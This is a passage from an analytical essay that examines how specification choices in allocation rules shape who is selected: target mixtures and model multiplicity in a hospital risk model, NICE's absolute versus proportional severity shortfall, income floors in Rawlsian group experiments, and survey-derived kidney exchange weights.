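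A single calculation is enough to establish that some other patients are selectable. Moving the weights from $w_0$ to the edge of the ball in the direction of $x_i$ gives patient $i$ the highest score that any model in the set allows. If this puts the patient in the top k, no further search is needed. Otherwise, another model may still put the patient there, because the move also changes everyone else's score. The researchers run an integer program, of the kind Marx and colleagues used, only for patients whose status neither shortcut settles.

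### Weighting several targets

An institution does not have to choose a single target. Watson-Daniels and colleagues study index models, which add up predictions of several targets using weights that the specifier chooses. If $s_i^{(t)}$ is the prediction of target $t$ for patient $i$, the index with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_T$ is

$$s_i(\alpha) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\, s_i^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t = 1$$

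Putting all the weight on one target is the same as predicting only that target. The predictions need a common scale, such as percentiles or standard deviations, before they are combined, and the choice of scale also affects who is selected.

Some public agencies already use indices of this kind. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which ranks homeless people for housing services, adds up predictions of three events in the following year: inpatient mental health treatment, a jail booking, and four or more emergency-room visits. An agency could instead combine the outcomes first and train one model to predict the combined outcome. With linear regression, both methods produce the same scores.

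Multi-target ambiguity is the share of all patients who get a place under some weights but not under others. It needs no baseline. For each patient, an integer program searches all possible weights for their best and worst ranks.

The search has to include weighted mixtures of the targets, because comparing only the separate targets can miss people whom a mixture would select. If the six applicants in the earlier example competed for just one place, A would win it on need alone and F on benefit alone. If the two scores had equal weight, B would win despite coming first on neither. Watson-Daniels and colleagues constructed a version of the hospital data in which this also happens. One target favoured young patients and another could favour old ones, while members of a protected group were mostly middle-aged. Some mixtures of the two targets selected more of this group than either target did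 alone.

The main test used the version of the hospital records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which is partly synthetic to protect patients' privacy. A separate linear regression predicted each of the three targets, and each model selected the top 3 percent of patients. The share of Black patients among those selected differed by more than 10 percentage points between the models, but on most measures the share of costs or illnesses that the selected patients accounted for differed by less than 5 points.

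They then searched for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3 percent. The best weights were 95 percent on chronic illnesses, 5 percent on total cost and zero on avoidable cost. Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe such an index as the "best of both worlds" because the hospital can keep separate forecasts for budgeting and combine them only to rank patients. Here, though, the best mixture was very close to predicting illness alone.

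Finally, they compared ambiguity within and across targets, using fewer features and patients to limit computation. Within a single target, ambiguity rose quickly with the tolerance and then levelled off, at slightly over 2 percent for total cost and just over 1 percent for chronic illnesses. Across the three targets, it was nearly 5 percent. They conclude that changing the target can alter who is selected considerably more than switching between nearly optimal models for one target.

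### Whether 2 percent and 5 percent are comparable

According to the formulas that Watson-Daniels and colleagues cite, the single-target figure is a percentage of the places and the multi-target figure is a percentage of the patients. With 1,000 patients and 30 places, 2 percent of the places is less than one patient, while 5 percent of the patients is 50 people. The multi-target figure also includes patients who could gain a place, and the single-target figure does not. The two figures therefore do not mean that the choice of target matters about two and a half times as much.

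A fairer comparison uses their count of stable cases, the patients who get a place whatever the weights. When 10 percent of patients were selected, more than half of the places went to stable cases. Every other selected patient would lose their place under some index with different weights. So less than half of the selected patients could lose their places, compared with 1 to 2 percent within a single target. When there were fewer places, the stable share was smaller, so a larger share of the selected patients could lose theirs.

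This comparison is rough, because both quantities depend on the number of places, but it suggests that the published figures, if anything, understate the difference. Even if the researchers divided both figures by the number of patients, the choice of target would still affect more than twice as many people as the choice of model.

The other difficulty is that the two searches had different limits. The search within a target counted only models whose loss was within the tolerance, while the search across targets allowed any weights, including full weight on cost, however poorly the resulting index predicted illness. Watson-Daniels and colleagues write that if each target is a reasonable basis for allocation, any mixture of them arguably is too. They add that without a baseline model, the idea of a Rashomon set does not naturally extend to several targets.

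The multi-target search could therefore move freely between three models that differ from the outset, while the single-target search had to stay close to one. Single-target ambiguity had stopped rising as the tolerance grew, which suggests that the tolerance made little difference, but only over the range tested. A large enough tolerance would admit every linear model, including one that reverses the sign of every weight and so ranks the patients in the opposite order. If fewer than half of the patients get a place, everyone the baseline selects would lose theirs under that model.

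A stricter test would admit an index only if it predicted each target nearly as well as the best model for that target. Some indices might fail. In the original hospital data, the patients whom the illness model selected accounted for about a quarter less of total costs than those whom the cost model selected. The test would show how much of the 5 percent remains after excluding indices that don't meet this accuracy requirement.

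However, a hospital has no reason to require accuracy on a target that it rejects as a measure of need. If it considers cost irrelevant, it should exclude indices that give cost much weight, even if they predict illness well. If it considers cost and illness equally legitimate aims, it may accept an index that predicts one of them poorly. In both cases, the hospital justifies its limits on the weights by the purpose of the programme. The free search shows how many patients could be affected if the hospital had decided only on the three candidate targets and nothing else about that purpose.

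### Counting equal-utility allocations

*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) begins by counting the ways to fill the places, without considering models. It classifies each candidate as qualified or unqualified, and defines the utility of a selection as the share of places that go to qualified people. Allocation multiplicity exists when several selections have equal, or nearly equal, utility. An equal-utility allocation is one with as many qualified people as the baseline selection.

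Suppose that 10 people compete for 5 places. Six of them are qualified, and the baseline selects four of these six and one of the four unqualified candidates. Any other selection of four qualified people and one unqualified person has the same utility. There are

$$\binom{6}{4}\cdot\binom{4}{1} = 15 \cdot 4 = 60$$

such selections, out of 252 possible ways to fill five places. In general, with $n$ candidates, $n'$ of them qualified, and $k$ places, $k'$ of which go to qualified people, the number is

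$$\binom{n'}{k'}\cdot\binom{n-n'}{k-k'}$$

The number of equal-utility allocations grows very quickly. If 50 of 100 candidates are qualified and 21 of the 25 places go to qualified people, there are about $2 \times 10^{19}$ such allocations.

In the small example, none of the ten people gets the same outcome in all 60 selections. Each qualified candidate gets a place in two thirds of them, and each unqualified candidate in a quarter. Jain and colleagues asked how much of this variation remains when an institution chooses only among accurate models and always selects the k people with the highest scores.

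They used the public hospital data again and counted patients as qualified if they would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the coming year. They rejected cost as a criterion because of the racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues had found. With a threshold of one, two or three illnesses, 55, 32 or 19 percent of patients qualified. For each threshold, they simulated programmes with places for 10, 25 or 50 percent of patients, running 250 simulations with 1,000 candidates for each combination.

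No one can list every neural network with a low loss, so the researchers sampled the Rashomon set in four ways. First, they built simple scoring systems, with whole-number points, from different subsets of the features. Second, they trained neural networks on different random samples of the training data. Third, they shuffled the data between rounds of training and counted the network after each round as a separate model, to avoid training so many networks from scratch. Fourth, they adjusted a trained network's weights to raise the scores of particular patients, stopping when the loss exceeded the tolerance. For each method, they kept only models whose validation loss was within 0.01 of that of the best model the method produced.

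The table gives the average results for programmes with places for 25 percent of patients, when 32 percent are qualified. The self-consistency column gives the average over all patients (the paper calls it pairwise consistency). The illness ratio is the average number of chronic illnesses among selected Black patients divided by the average among selected White patients. The table shows the lowest ratio in each set of selections.

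| Source of the selections | Models | Distinct selections | Self-consistency | Qualified patients never selected | Lowest illness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different feature subsets | 1,674 | 502 | 95% | 10.3% | 1.12 |
| Different training samples | 997 | 997 | 97% | 16.3% | 1.12 |
| Shuffled data order | 959 | 75 | 99% | 28.5% | 1.19 |
| Adjusted network weights | 999 | 54 | 99% | 26.5% | 1.18 |
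| All equal-utility allocations | none | not listed | 80% | 0% | 0.86 (reference selection) |

The 999 models with adjusted weights produced only 54 different sets of selected patients, because most changes in scores left the same people in the top 25 percent. Under every model, about 87 or 88 percent of places went to qualified patients.

### How much the models leave out

Across the settings that Jain and colleagues emphasize, self-consistency was about 95 percent or higher for the models and about 75 percent for all equal-utility allocations. The second figure can be calculated without a model. In the setting shown in the table, an equal-utility allocation selects about 219 of the 320 qualified patients and 31 of the other 680. Two allocations drawn at random therefore agree about a qualified patient 57 percent of the time and about an unqualified one 91 percent of the time, or 80 percent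 of the time across all patients. Even a lottery that ignored illness would reach 62.5 percent, because each draw leaves out three quarters of the patients.

As in Catalonia, the choice of model affected many individuals even though the models agreed closely on average. When the models used different subsets of features, about 80 percent of qualified patients got a place under some models but not others.

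The patients whom no model selected are the more serious problem for anyone who hopes that hospitals using different models will give people different chances. In the setting shown, between 10 and nearly 30 percent of qualified patients never got a place, depending on the sampling method. This figure varied with the number of places and the share of patients who qualified. It was between 1 and 3 percent with places for half the patients and 19 percent qualified, and between 46 and 81 percent with places for 10 percent and 55 percent qualified. In the latter case, any single selection had to leave out at least 450 of the 550 qualified patients because there were only 100 places, but different selections could have served different people.

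These figures also depend on how thoroughly the researchers searched. The method that used different feature subsets missed far fewer qualified patients than the one that shuffled the data, and combining the methods could only reduce the number missed. A patient-by-patient search of the whole Rashomon set might reduce it further.

Jain and colleagues attribute the narrow range of selections partly to always taking the highest scores and partly to the data. Black patients had lower predictions than equally sick White patients across all the models, even though the models predicted illness rather than cost. One possible reason is that most of the features were the previous year's spending on different kinds of care, so differences in access to care could still bias the scores despite the change of target.

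### Illness ratios and older patients

The illness ratio is meant to detect whether Black patients have to be sicker than White patients to get a place. In the setting shown, the lowest ratio among the sampled models was between 1.12 and 1.19. Jain and colleagues also constructed an equal-utility allocation that takes the required number of qualified patients, sickest first, then fills the remaining places with unqualified patients in the same way, alternating between Black and White patients when there are ties. Its ratio was 0.86, so they conclude that there are less discriminatory selections that the sampled models did not produce.

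However, a ratio above 1 does not by itself show that a selection holds Black patients to a higher standard. Black patients in the original data had more chronic illnesses on average (1.9, against 1.2 for White patients), so the selected Black patients could be sicker on average even if everyone faced the same threshold. With places for half the patients and 32 percent qualified, the reference selection still takes patients in order of illness, but its ratio is 1.21, only slightly below the models' 1.25 to 1.31.

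The result also varies with the number of places. When only 10 percent of patients could enrol, some sampled models had lower ratios than the reference selection. Jain and colleagues point out that selecting the least ill Black patients and the most ill White patients would lower the ratio further, though few people would call that selection fairer. The stronger finding is that the reference selection gives places to sicker patients without reducing utility as they define it.

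They also tested an ensemble, which averages the predictions of all the models and selects the patients with the highest averages. The patients it selected were older than those in an equal-utility allocation drawn at random, with far fewer young adults. Some difference is expected because older people are sicker. The random allocation also fills about an eighth of its places from the unqualified patients without regard to their risk, which brings in younger people whom no sensible model would select. The comparison shows that averaging accurate models does not produce a typical equal-utility allocation, but it does not show that the ensemble treats young patients unfairly.

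### Equal utility only in hindsight

Nobody knows which patients are qualified until the following year, when their illnesses have appeared. A hospital can then work out that 60 or $10^{19}$ other selections would have done as well as its own, but it could not have chosen one of them on purpose. Most of these selections pass over patients with high predicted risk in favour of patients with low predicted risk who happened to fall ill, so they would have looked much worse than the hospital's own selection at the time of the decision. On this objection, equal-utility allocations are not options in the way that members of the Rashomon set are, because a developer can find and use those members.

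Jain and colleagues concede that selecting the patients with the highest predictions may be the best a hospital can do with the information it has. They reply that most decision-makers ultimately care about the utility they achieve, not the utility they expected. Knowing that many other selections would have achieved the same utility should encourage a hospital to collect information that would help it find them. It can also use past data with known outcomes to compare its selections with the equal-utility ones and see which kinds of patients its models tend to miss. They add that allocating some of the places by lottery reduced utility by only about 1 percentage point in most of their simulations.

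The reply is a good argument for auditing, because if a model repeatedly passes over young patients who later turn out to be qualified, the hospital can act on that pattern. It is a weaker argument against a particular decision. The 60 allocations show only that the result could have been different without being worse, and a patient who was passed over cannot point to a rule that would have selected them and that the hospital had reason to think equally good.

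The number of tied selections also depends on treating all qualified patients alike. When the threshold is two chronic illnesses, a patient with two adds as much to utility as a patient with seven. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they do not consider differences in benefit among qualified people. If utility were the total number of illnesses among the selected patients, far fewer selections would tie. The threshold is thus another encoding of need, and it determines both who qualifies and how many selections tie.

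Even a perfect forecast would not remove the choice entirely. In the example of 10 people, six are qualified for five places, so the institution could give every place to a qualified candidate in six ways, each leaving out a different one of the six. If it breaks the tie by taking the sickest first, that decision rests on a view about whose need matters more, which the forecast of who is qualified does not provide.

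## Severity of illness in health-care priorities: two formulas for one principle

*The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare* explains that when public health services in Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom decide which treatments to fund, they account for justice mainly through the severity of illness. The more severe a condition, the more the service will pay for the same gain in health. Officials therefore need to quantify severity, and they choose between two formulas that can rank the same groups of patients in opposite orders. They make this choice without a trained model.

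### A difference and a ratio

Both formulas measure health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year at half of full quality counts as half. Let $Q_h$ be the QALYs that people of a given age and sex can expect over the rest of their lives, and $Q_c$ the QALYs that patients of the same age and sex can expect with the disease under current care. Absolute shortfall is the difference between them, and proportional shortfall is that difference as a share of what the patients would otherwise have had:

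$$\text{absolute shortfall} = Q_h - Q_c \qquad\qquad \text{proportional shortfall} = \frac{Q_h - Q_c}{Q_h}$$

Economists estimate the two inputs from life tables, quality-of-life surveys and models of disease progression. These estimates can be wrong, but better ones would not show which formula to use, because both formulas take the same inputs. The formulas differ only in whether they divide the loss by $Q_h$, and therefore in whether it matters how much healthy life the patients would have had left without the disease.

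Norway uses absolute shortfall and the Netherlands proportional shortfall, according to *A QALY is [still] a QALY is [still] a QALY?*. The Dutch limit on what a QALY may cost rises with proportional shortfall, from €20,000 to €50,000 and then €80,000. England uses both formulas. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new treatments the National Health Service (NHS) must fund there. NICE (2022) defines severity in its manual, last updated in March 2026, as the future health that people with a condition lose under standard care, which can be measured as a difference (absolute shortfall) or a ratio (proportional shortfall).

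### Why the formulas treat ages differently

One argument for absolute shortfall comes from the philosophy of death. According to the life-comparative account, death is bad for people to the extent that it deprives them of good life they would otherwise have had, so dying at 20 is usually worse than dying at 80. Ehlert (2024), in *Severity and death*, argues that absolute shortfall closely resembles this account and gains some support from it, and that proportional shortfall is hard to support with any theory of why death is bad.

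The drawback is that older people have too little healthy life left to lose a large amount of it. Under this formula, NICE requires an absolute shortfall of at least 12 QALYs for extra priority. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, calculate that the average person's expected remaining QALYs fall below 12 at about age 62, so patients older than that could hardly ever qualify, however ill they were.

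Proportional shortfall avoids this. A woman of 80 who loses nine tenths of her remaining healthy life has lost nearly all she had to look forward to, and the formula gives her the same score as a young woman who loses nine tenths of hers. Critics can object to this equal treatment because a child who loses 54 of 60 healthy years gets the same score as someone who loses 5.4 of 6.

Proportional shortfall can favour younger patients. A disease that leaves patients with 2 QALYs takes 90 percent from those who expected 20, but only 75 percent from those who expected 8. In the treatments that NICE has appraised, however, average proportional shortfall was about 0.55 for patients under 40 and peaked soon after 60, whereas average absolute shortfall fell with age. The older patients presumably had more of the diseases, such as advanced cancers, that take most of a person's remaining life.

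Both formulas count health only from the moment when patients would receive the new treatment, as Wailoo (2024) points out in *A guide to calculating severity shortfall for NICE evaluations*. Two 60-year-olds with the same prognosis therefore get the same score, even if one has been ill since childhood. *Adaptation and illness severity* lists pain, anxiety and reduced social functioning among the factors that bear on severity. The defensible set for "sicker patients deserve priority" could thus include rules that count health over a whole life or give most weight to present suffering.

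### Two groups of patients

Suppose patients in Group 1 would expect 50 QALYs without their disease but expect 30 with it, a loss of 20 QALYs, or 40 percent. Patients in Group 2 would expect 6 QALYs without their disease but expect 0.6 with it, a loss of 5.4 QALYs, or 90 percent. Group 1 is worse off by absolute shortfall and Group 2 by proportional shortfall.

NICE turns each measure into a weight and multiplies the QALYs gained from a new treatment by that weight. A shortfall exactly on a cut-off gets the higher weight.

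| Weight | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 12 QALYs | less than 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 QALYs | 85% to 95% |
| 1.7 | at least 18 QALYs | at least 95% |

If these bands applied directly to the example, Group 1 would get a weight of 1.7 under absolute shortfall and 1 under proportional shortfall. Group 2 would get 1 and 1.2, respectively, so each formula would give extra weight to a different group.

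NICE, however, discounts future health by 3.5 percent a year before it calculates either shortfall, so a healthy year 50 years from now counts for less than a fifth of a healthy year now. Suppose Group 1 would have had 50 years in full health, and the disease lowers their quality of life to 0.6 throughout, leaving them 30 QALYs instead of 50. Discounting reduces the 50 QALYs to about 23.5 and the 30 to about 14.1, so the shortfall is 9.4 and the group gets no extra weight. If the disease instead removed the last 20 of the 50 years, the discounted shortfall would be only about 5. Group 2 keeps its weight of 1.2 because all of its losses occur soon.

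Patients have to be both very young and very ill to have a shortfall of 18 discounted QALYs. A third group, of small children, would expect 24 discounted QALYs without their disease and expects 5 with it. Their shortfall is 19 QALYs, or 79 percent, so they get a weight of 1.7 by absolute shortfall and 1 by proportional shortfall. The formulas therefore still conflict after NICE's discounting, but the conflict is now over the children and Group 2. The choice of discount rate is also part of the encoding, and in this example it determines whether Group 1 counts as severely ill.

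### Taking the higher weight

NICE calculates the weight under both formulas and applies the higher one, so the children get 1.7 and Group 2 gets 1.2. A condition that qualifies under both formulas gets no extra weight for doing so. The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation, regards the two measures as complementary and says that together they define severity relatively broadly.

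NICE's rule, though, amounts to using absolute shortfall for younger patients and proportional shortfall for older ones. Patients with a proportional shortfall of exactly 85 percent have an absolute shortfall of $0.85\,Q_h$, which is at least 12 when $Q_h$ is at least $12/0.85$, or about 14.1 QALYs. People can expect that many at about age 55. Below that age, only the absolute cut-off affects who gets extra weight, because every group that passes the proportional cut-off also passes the absolute one. Above it, the reverse holds. For the weight of 1.7, Wailoo and colleagues put the switch at about age 48.

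Like the lowest-risk policy proposed for Catalan prisons, the rule gives everyone the more favourable of the available results, but money spent on one treatment cannot be spent on others. Suppose a health service can afford two of three programmes, each costing £1.2 million. One treats the severely ill children, another treats Group 2, and the third treats a milder condition that earns no extra weight under either formula. The table shows the QALYs each programme adds, multiplied by the programme's weight.

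| Programme | QALYs added | Weighted by absolute shortfall | Weighted by proportional shortfall | Weighted by the higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 30 | 51 | 30 | 51 |
| Group 2 | 40 | 40 | 48 | 48 |
| Milder condition | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |

With absolute shortfall, the service funds the children and the milder condition. With proportional shortfall, it funds Group 2 and the milder condition. With the higher of the two weights, it funds the children and Group 2, so patients with the milder condition lose the treatment they would get under either formula alone. This combined rule also produces the least health, at 70 QALYs, compared with 76 under absolute shortfall and 86 under proportional shortfall.

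In practice, NICE appraises treatments separately and compares the cost of each with a standard range, which the government recently raised to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, as NICE announced in April 2026. The range represents the care that the NHS could have bought with the same money. At £35,000 per QALY, spending £1.2 million on the children means that other patients lose about 34 QALYs. The children gain 30, so total health falls by about 4 QALYs, but after weighting, the programme shows a net gain of about 17. NICE wants its committees to see both figures. It accepts that a treatment may be approved even if it reduces the population's total health, because it sees an ethical reason to value the gains of severely ill patients more.

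The patients who lose out as a result are hard to identify. NICE says it lacks full information about the costs and benefits of everything the NHS provides, so it cannot tell which services will shrink to pay for a new drug. A manufacturer or patient group can show that a different formula would have helped a particular treatment, but patients who are worse off under the current rule generally do not know that it affected them.

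### How many treatments depend on the formula

Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues had access to the confidential figures behind NICE's appraisals. Their counts show how often the two formulas disagree. They calculated both shortfalls for 464 decisions from 2009 to early 2021, before the severity weights existed, and collected them for 91 decisions made under the new rule up to August 2024. An appraisal can contain several decisions when it covers several treatments or patient groups. The last three rows of the table follow from the others by subtraction.

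| | Before the weights | Under the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 464 | 91 |
| Extra weight by absolute shortfall | 122 | 14 |
| Extra weight by proportional shortfall | 132 | 25 |
| Extra weight by at least one | 174 | 32 |
| Extra weight by both | 80 | 7 |
| By absolute shortfall only | 42 | 7 |
| By proportional shortfall only | 52 | 18 |

In the older sample, 94 decisions (20 percent) would get extra weight under one formula but not the other. In the newer sample, 25 decisions (27 percent) would. These percentages are the ambiguity between the two formulas, calculated over decisions instead of people. They do not show how many patients are affected, since one decision may concern a few hundred people and another many thousands.

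The formulas differ most for the most severe conditions. Of the 38 older decisions that would get a weight of 1.7, only three would get it under both formulas. None of the ten newer decisions with that weight qualified for it under both. All seven of the newer decisions with a proportional shortfall of at least 95 percent had an absolute shortfall below 12 QALYs, so their weight would have dropped from 1.7 to 1 if NICE had used absolute shortfall alone.

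The older figures are incomplete, because the researchers could not calculate shortfalls for more than a third of the decisions from that period. The newer sample is small, and its results changed as it grew. *Severity Weights in NICE Technology Appraisals* (Wailoo, 2024) examined the first 68 decisions under the weights. Of these, 6 percent passed the absolute cut-off of 12 QALYs, compared with 26 percent of the older decisions, and one received extra weight because of absolute shortfall alone.

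### How NICE chose the cut-offs

The severity weights replaced an "end of life" rule that NICE had used since 2009. That rule gave a weight of about 1.7 to treatments that extended life by at least three months for patients with less than two years to live. NICE gave two reasons for the change in its consultation paper *Review of methods for health technology evaluation programmes* (2021). It had evidence that society puts extra value on health gains in very severe disease, but none that society values treatment at the end of life above other treatment. It also thought it fairer to help severely ill patients whatever their disease, since the old rule had mainly benefited cancer treatments.

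These reasons support giving priority to severe illness, but they do not determine where severe illness begins. NICE chose the cut-offs and weights so that the new rule would cost about as much as the old end-of-life rule. Assuming for simplicity that every decision cost the same, it adjusted them until the average weight across 364 past decisions matched the average under the old rule. It added another 100 decisions after the consultation. In the combined sample, 81 decisions had met the end-of-life criteria. Weighting these at 1.7 and the rest at 1 gives an average of 1.12, as do the severity weights.

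Many other rules would have passed this test, because NICE had four cut-offs and two weights to set, and a single average cannot determine six numbers. At the current cut-offs, the published counts imply an average weight of 1.06 for absolute shortfall alone and 1.09 for proportional shortfall alone. NICE could therefore have used either formula alone, lowered the cut-offs until the average reached 1.12, and described the result as cost-neutral. Each version would have given priority to a different set of patients. Because NICE counted both formulas, patients had to be more severely ill to qualify than they would have under one formula at the same cost.

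Cost neutrality also meant that some patients would lose from the change. Of the 81 decisions that had met the end-of-life criteria, 16 would get a weight of 1.7 under the new rule, 58 would get 1.2 and seven would get no extra weight. About a quarter of the remaining decisions would gain. In 2024, the charity Breast Cancer Now blamed the new weights for NICE's rejection of Enhertu, a drug for a type of advanced breast cancer, as National Health Executive reported.

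Drug companies complained that NICE was applying the weights less often than it had promised. NICE's board paper *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) recommended no change for now and more research on public preferences. In their later comparison, Wailoo and colleagues found an average weight of 1.125 in the 91 newer decisions, close to the target, and concluded that the rule was working as intended. NICE funded this study and employed four of its six authors. The conclusion refers to the average weight, which could be on target even if the cut-offs selected the wrong patients.

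### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, NICE commissioned The Social Agency to run a public dialogue on whether and how NICE should take severity into account. The bands have not changed so far, and the September 2026 update of Wailoo's guide still listed them.

NICE did change how it measures quality of life. It uses EQ-5D, a questionnaire about five aspects of health, and in August 2026 it switched from a version with three possible answers per question to one with five. The new version generally gives higher values to the same states of health, for both patients and the general population, so it changes both inputs to the shortfall formulas.

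Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava (2026), in *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?*, estimated the effect on 39 past decisions. Proportional shortfall fell in all but one, while absolute shortfall rose in 21, including every cancer treatment. The weight NICE would apply changed in only one case, from 1.7 to 1.2. The choice of formula mattered far more. Even with the new values, 11 of the 39 decisions would get extra weight under one formula and none under the other.

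## Lay fairness judgements turned into rules: income floors and kidney exchange

NICE set its severity cut-offs several years before it commissioned a public dialogue about severity. An institution could instead ask people what they consider fair first, then build a rule from their answers. That rule would have a better claim to express public values, but the specifier might still have a lot to decide. In experiments on income distribution, most groups of students chose the same principle but attached very different figures to it. In a study of kidney exchange, researchers collected more than 8,000 judgements about patients and still had to choose between several ways of turning them into a rule.

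### Choosing a principle without knowing one's income

The income experiments grew out of a dispute between the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls over how people would want income distributed if they did not know which share they would get. People in that position cannot favour themselves, so their choice has some claim to be fair. Harsanyi argued that they would maximize the group's total utility, while Rawls argued that they would make the worst-off person as well off as possible, a rule he called the difference principle. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested whether real groups would agree unanimously, as Rawls predicted, and whether they would agree on his principle.

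*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports 98 such experiments with students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. In each, five students read about four principles: maximizing the lowest income, maximizing the average income, maximizing the average with an income floor, and maximizing the average with a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Anyone who proposed a floor or a limit had to name an amount. The students took a test on the principles and, in most versions, practised applying them for small payments.

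The group then discussed the principles, usually for about 25 minutes, and voted by secret ballot. If the vote was unanimous, the researchers drew an income distribution that fitted the chosen principle and assigned each student at random to one of its five income classes, which determined the student's pay. If the group could not agree, the researchers drew from all the distributions. In a later version, the students earned their incomes by correcting spelling mistakes in a sociology text, and the researchers taxed and redistributed the earnings according to the principle. Some of these groups decided by majority vote, and ten had no choice of principle.

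Of the 81 groups that agreed on a principle, 63 chose the highest average with a floor, ten the highest average alone, seven a limit on the gap, and one the difference principle. Seven other groups failed to agree, all in Warsaw, where the researchers had mistakenly cut off the discussion after five minutes. Rawls was therefore largely right that people would agree, but wrong that they would choose the difference principle. Many students wanted a floor so that nobody would go hungry, and no ceiling so that people would still have a reason to work.

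The agreement was partly a compromise. In 74 percent of the groups that had to agree unanimously and did, at least one member preferred a different principle. The students also played for small sums, whereas Rawls and Harsanyi were concerned with people's prospects in life. Still, the floor was the most popular choice at all four universities, including the one in communist Poland.

### Floors from $2,000 to $24,000

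Two of the 63 groups defined their floor by a formula based on average income. The other 61 named an annual household income, ranging from $2,000 to $24,000, with half between $10,000 and $13,000. The Polish groups' floors averaged $19,733, while the averages at the North American universities were between $10,269 and $11,272. But even within North America, the floors ranged from $2,000 to $23,400.

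One practice exercise shows how much these differences can matter. It offered four income distributions, here labelled W to Z. The principle selects the distribution with the highest average income among those that meet the floor. If none does, the researchers' instructions were to select the one with the highest achievable floor. The last column shows the results of applying the 61 floors to this exercise.

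| Distribution | Lowest income | Average income | Floors that select it | Groups with such a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | $6,000 | $26,000 | up to $6,000 | 5 |
| X | $10,000 | $23,500 | over $6,000, up to $10,000 | 18 |
| Y | $12,000 | $20,000 | over $10,000, up to $12,000 | 16 |
| Z | $13,000 | $19,000 | over $12,000 | 22 |

Maximizing the average alone would select W, and the difference principle would select Z. Groups that chose the same principle could therefore end up with either distribution, depending on the floor they set. One student warned during the discussions that a very high floor was much like maximizing the lowest income. Two groups drawn at random from the 61 would select the same distribution only 28 percent of the time, or 27 percent without the Polish groups.

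The exercise probably exaggerates the disagreement. The researchers used it to teach students how the principles differ, and the groups later set their floors without knowing which distributions were available. A group that asked for $12,500 might have accepted $12,000 if it had seen what the extra $500 would cost.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer examined why the floors varied between groups. Changing the stakes or removing the word "justice" from the instructions made no significant difference. But group members' average support for income redistribution, measured by a questionnaire, accounted for 44 percent of the variation, or 57 percent when combined with location. Personal characteristics hardly predicted which principle a group chose.

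They conclude that the principle came from impartial reasoning, while the floor was a bargain between people who gave different weight to need, earnings and incentives. They do not think this undermines the principle, since a fair floor for China need not be a fair floor for the United States. That is a reasonable defence of the principle, but not of the amounts. If a choice gets its moral authority from impartiality, a floor that depends on the politics of the five people who set it has less of that authority, and the choice between W and Z depends on the floor.

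### What else a floor leaves open

Even groups that chose the same floor might have meant different things by it. The instructions allowed them to name either a fixed amount or an amount below the highest achievable floor. A floor can also be a share of average income. In the exercise, a floor of $10,000 and a floor of 40 percent of the average both select X. If every income doubled, the 40 percent floor would still select X. But all four distributions would meet the $10,000 floor, so that floor would select W, in which the poorest get least.

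The experiments treated the floor as a strict constraint, so a distribution that missed it by one dollar lost to any that met it. A specifier could instead subtract a penalty for falling short. If $F$ is the floor and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each dollar of shortfall, the rule selects the distribution with the highest

$$\text{average income} - \lambda \cdot \max(0,\ F - \text{lowest income})$$

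With a floor of $12,000, a strict constraint selects Y. A penalty of $1 per dollar of shortfall selects X, because its average of $23,500 falls to $21,500 after the penalty, which is more than Y's $20,000. Any penalty above $1.75 selects Y, and any below about 63 cents selects W. Students who wanted to guarantee everyone enough to eat would probably reject a light penalty as a reading of their principle. Those who cared more about incentives might prefer a moderate penalty to a strict floor, since a small shortfall would then not rule out a large gain in average income.

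The principle also does not determine whom the floor protects. Several groups argued about whether it should cover people who could work but chose not to.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer had to make some of these decisions themselves when they redistributed the students' earnings. They taxed all incomes above the floor at the same rate. To preserve an incentive to work, they capped the floor at 80 percent of the average income, and they encoded the difference principle as a floor at that cap. For the ten groups that had no say, they imposed a floor of $9,900, the average of the floors in the earlier experiments. Using the median instead of the average can change the result. Across all 61 floors, the average is $12,169, which selects Z in the exercise, and the median is $12,000, which selects Y.

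### From survey answers to weights for kidney patients

Asking people about particular cases instead of general principles might leave less room for interpretation, and kidney exchange offers a way to test this. Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. An exchange looks for two such pairs in which each donor can give to the other pair's patient, or for three or four pairs that can swap in a cycle. Exchanges keep the cycles short because all the operations have to happen at once, or a donor could back out after their own patient had received a kidney.

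A matching is a set of swaps in which no pair takes part twice. Exchanges use software to find the best matching, usually by giving each possible transplant a weight. In the American national exchange, a committee sets the weights. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, derived weights from public judgements instead. They present their method as a proof of concept and advise against using the resulting weights on real patients.

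They first asked 100 people on Amazon's online job marketplace Mechanical Turk which patient attributes a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to. Age received 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Health problems that people see as controllable, such as those caused by diet or drug use, received 53 and 5, and general health unrelated to kidney disease received 44 and 9. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5.

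The researchers kept the three most popular attributes because of this drop. However, all eight categories they list, including criminal record and contribution to society, had more mentions in favour than against. The researchers acknowledge that using age as an example in the instructions probably made people more likely to mention it. They add that more people might have supported using criminal records if asked about them directly.

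Next, they gave each attribute two values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This makes eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people each decided which patient in every pair should get a single kidney, which produced 8,092 choices.

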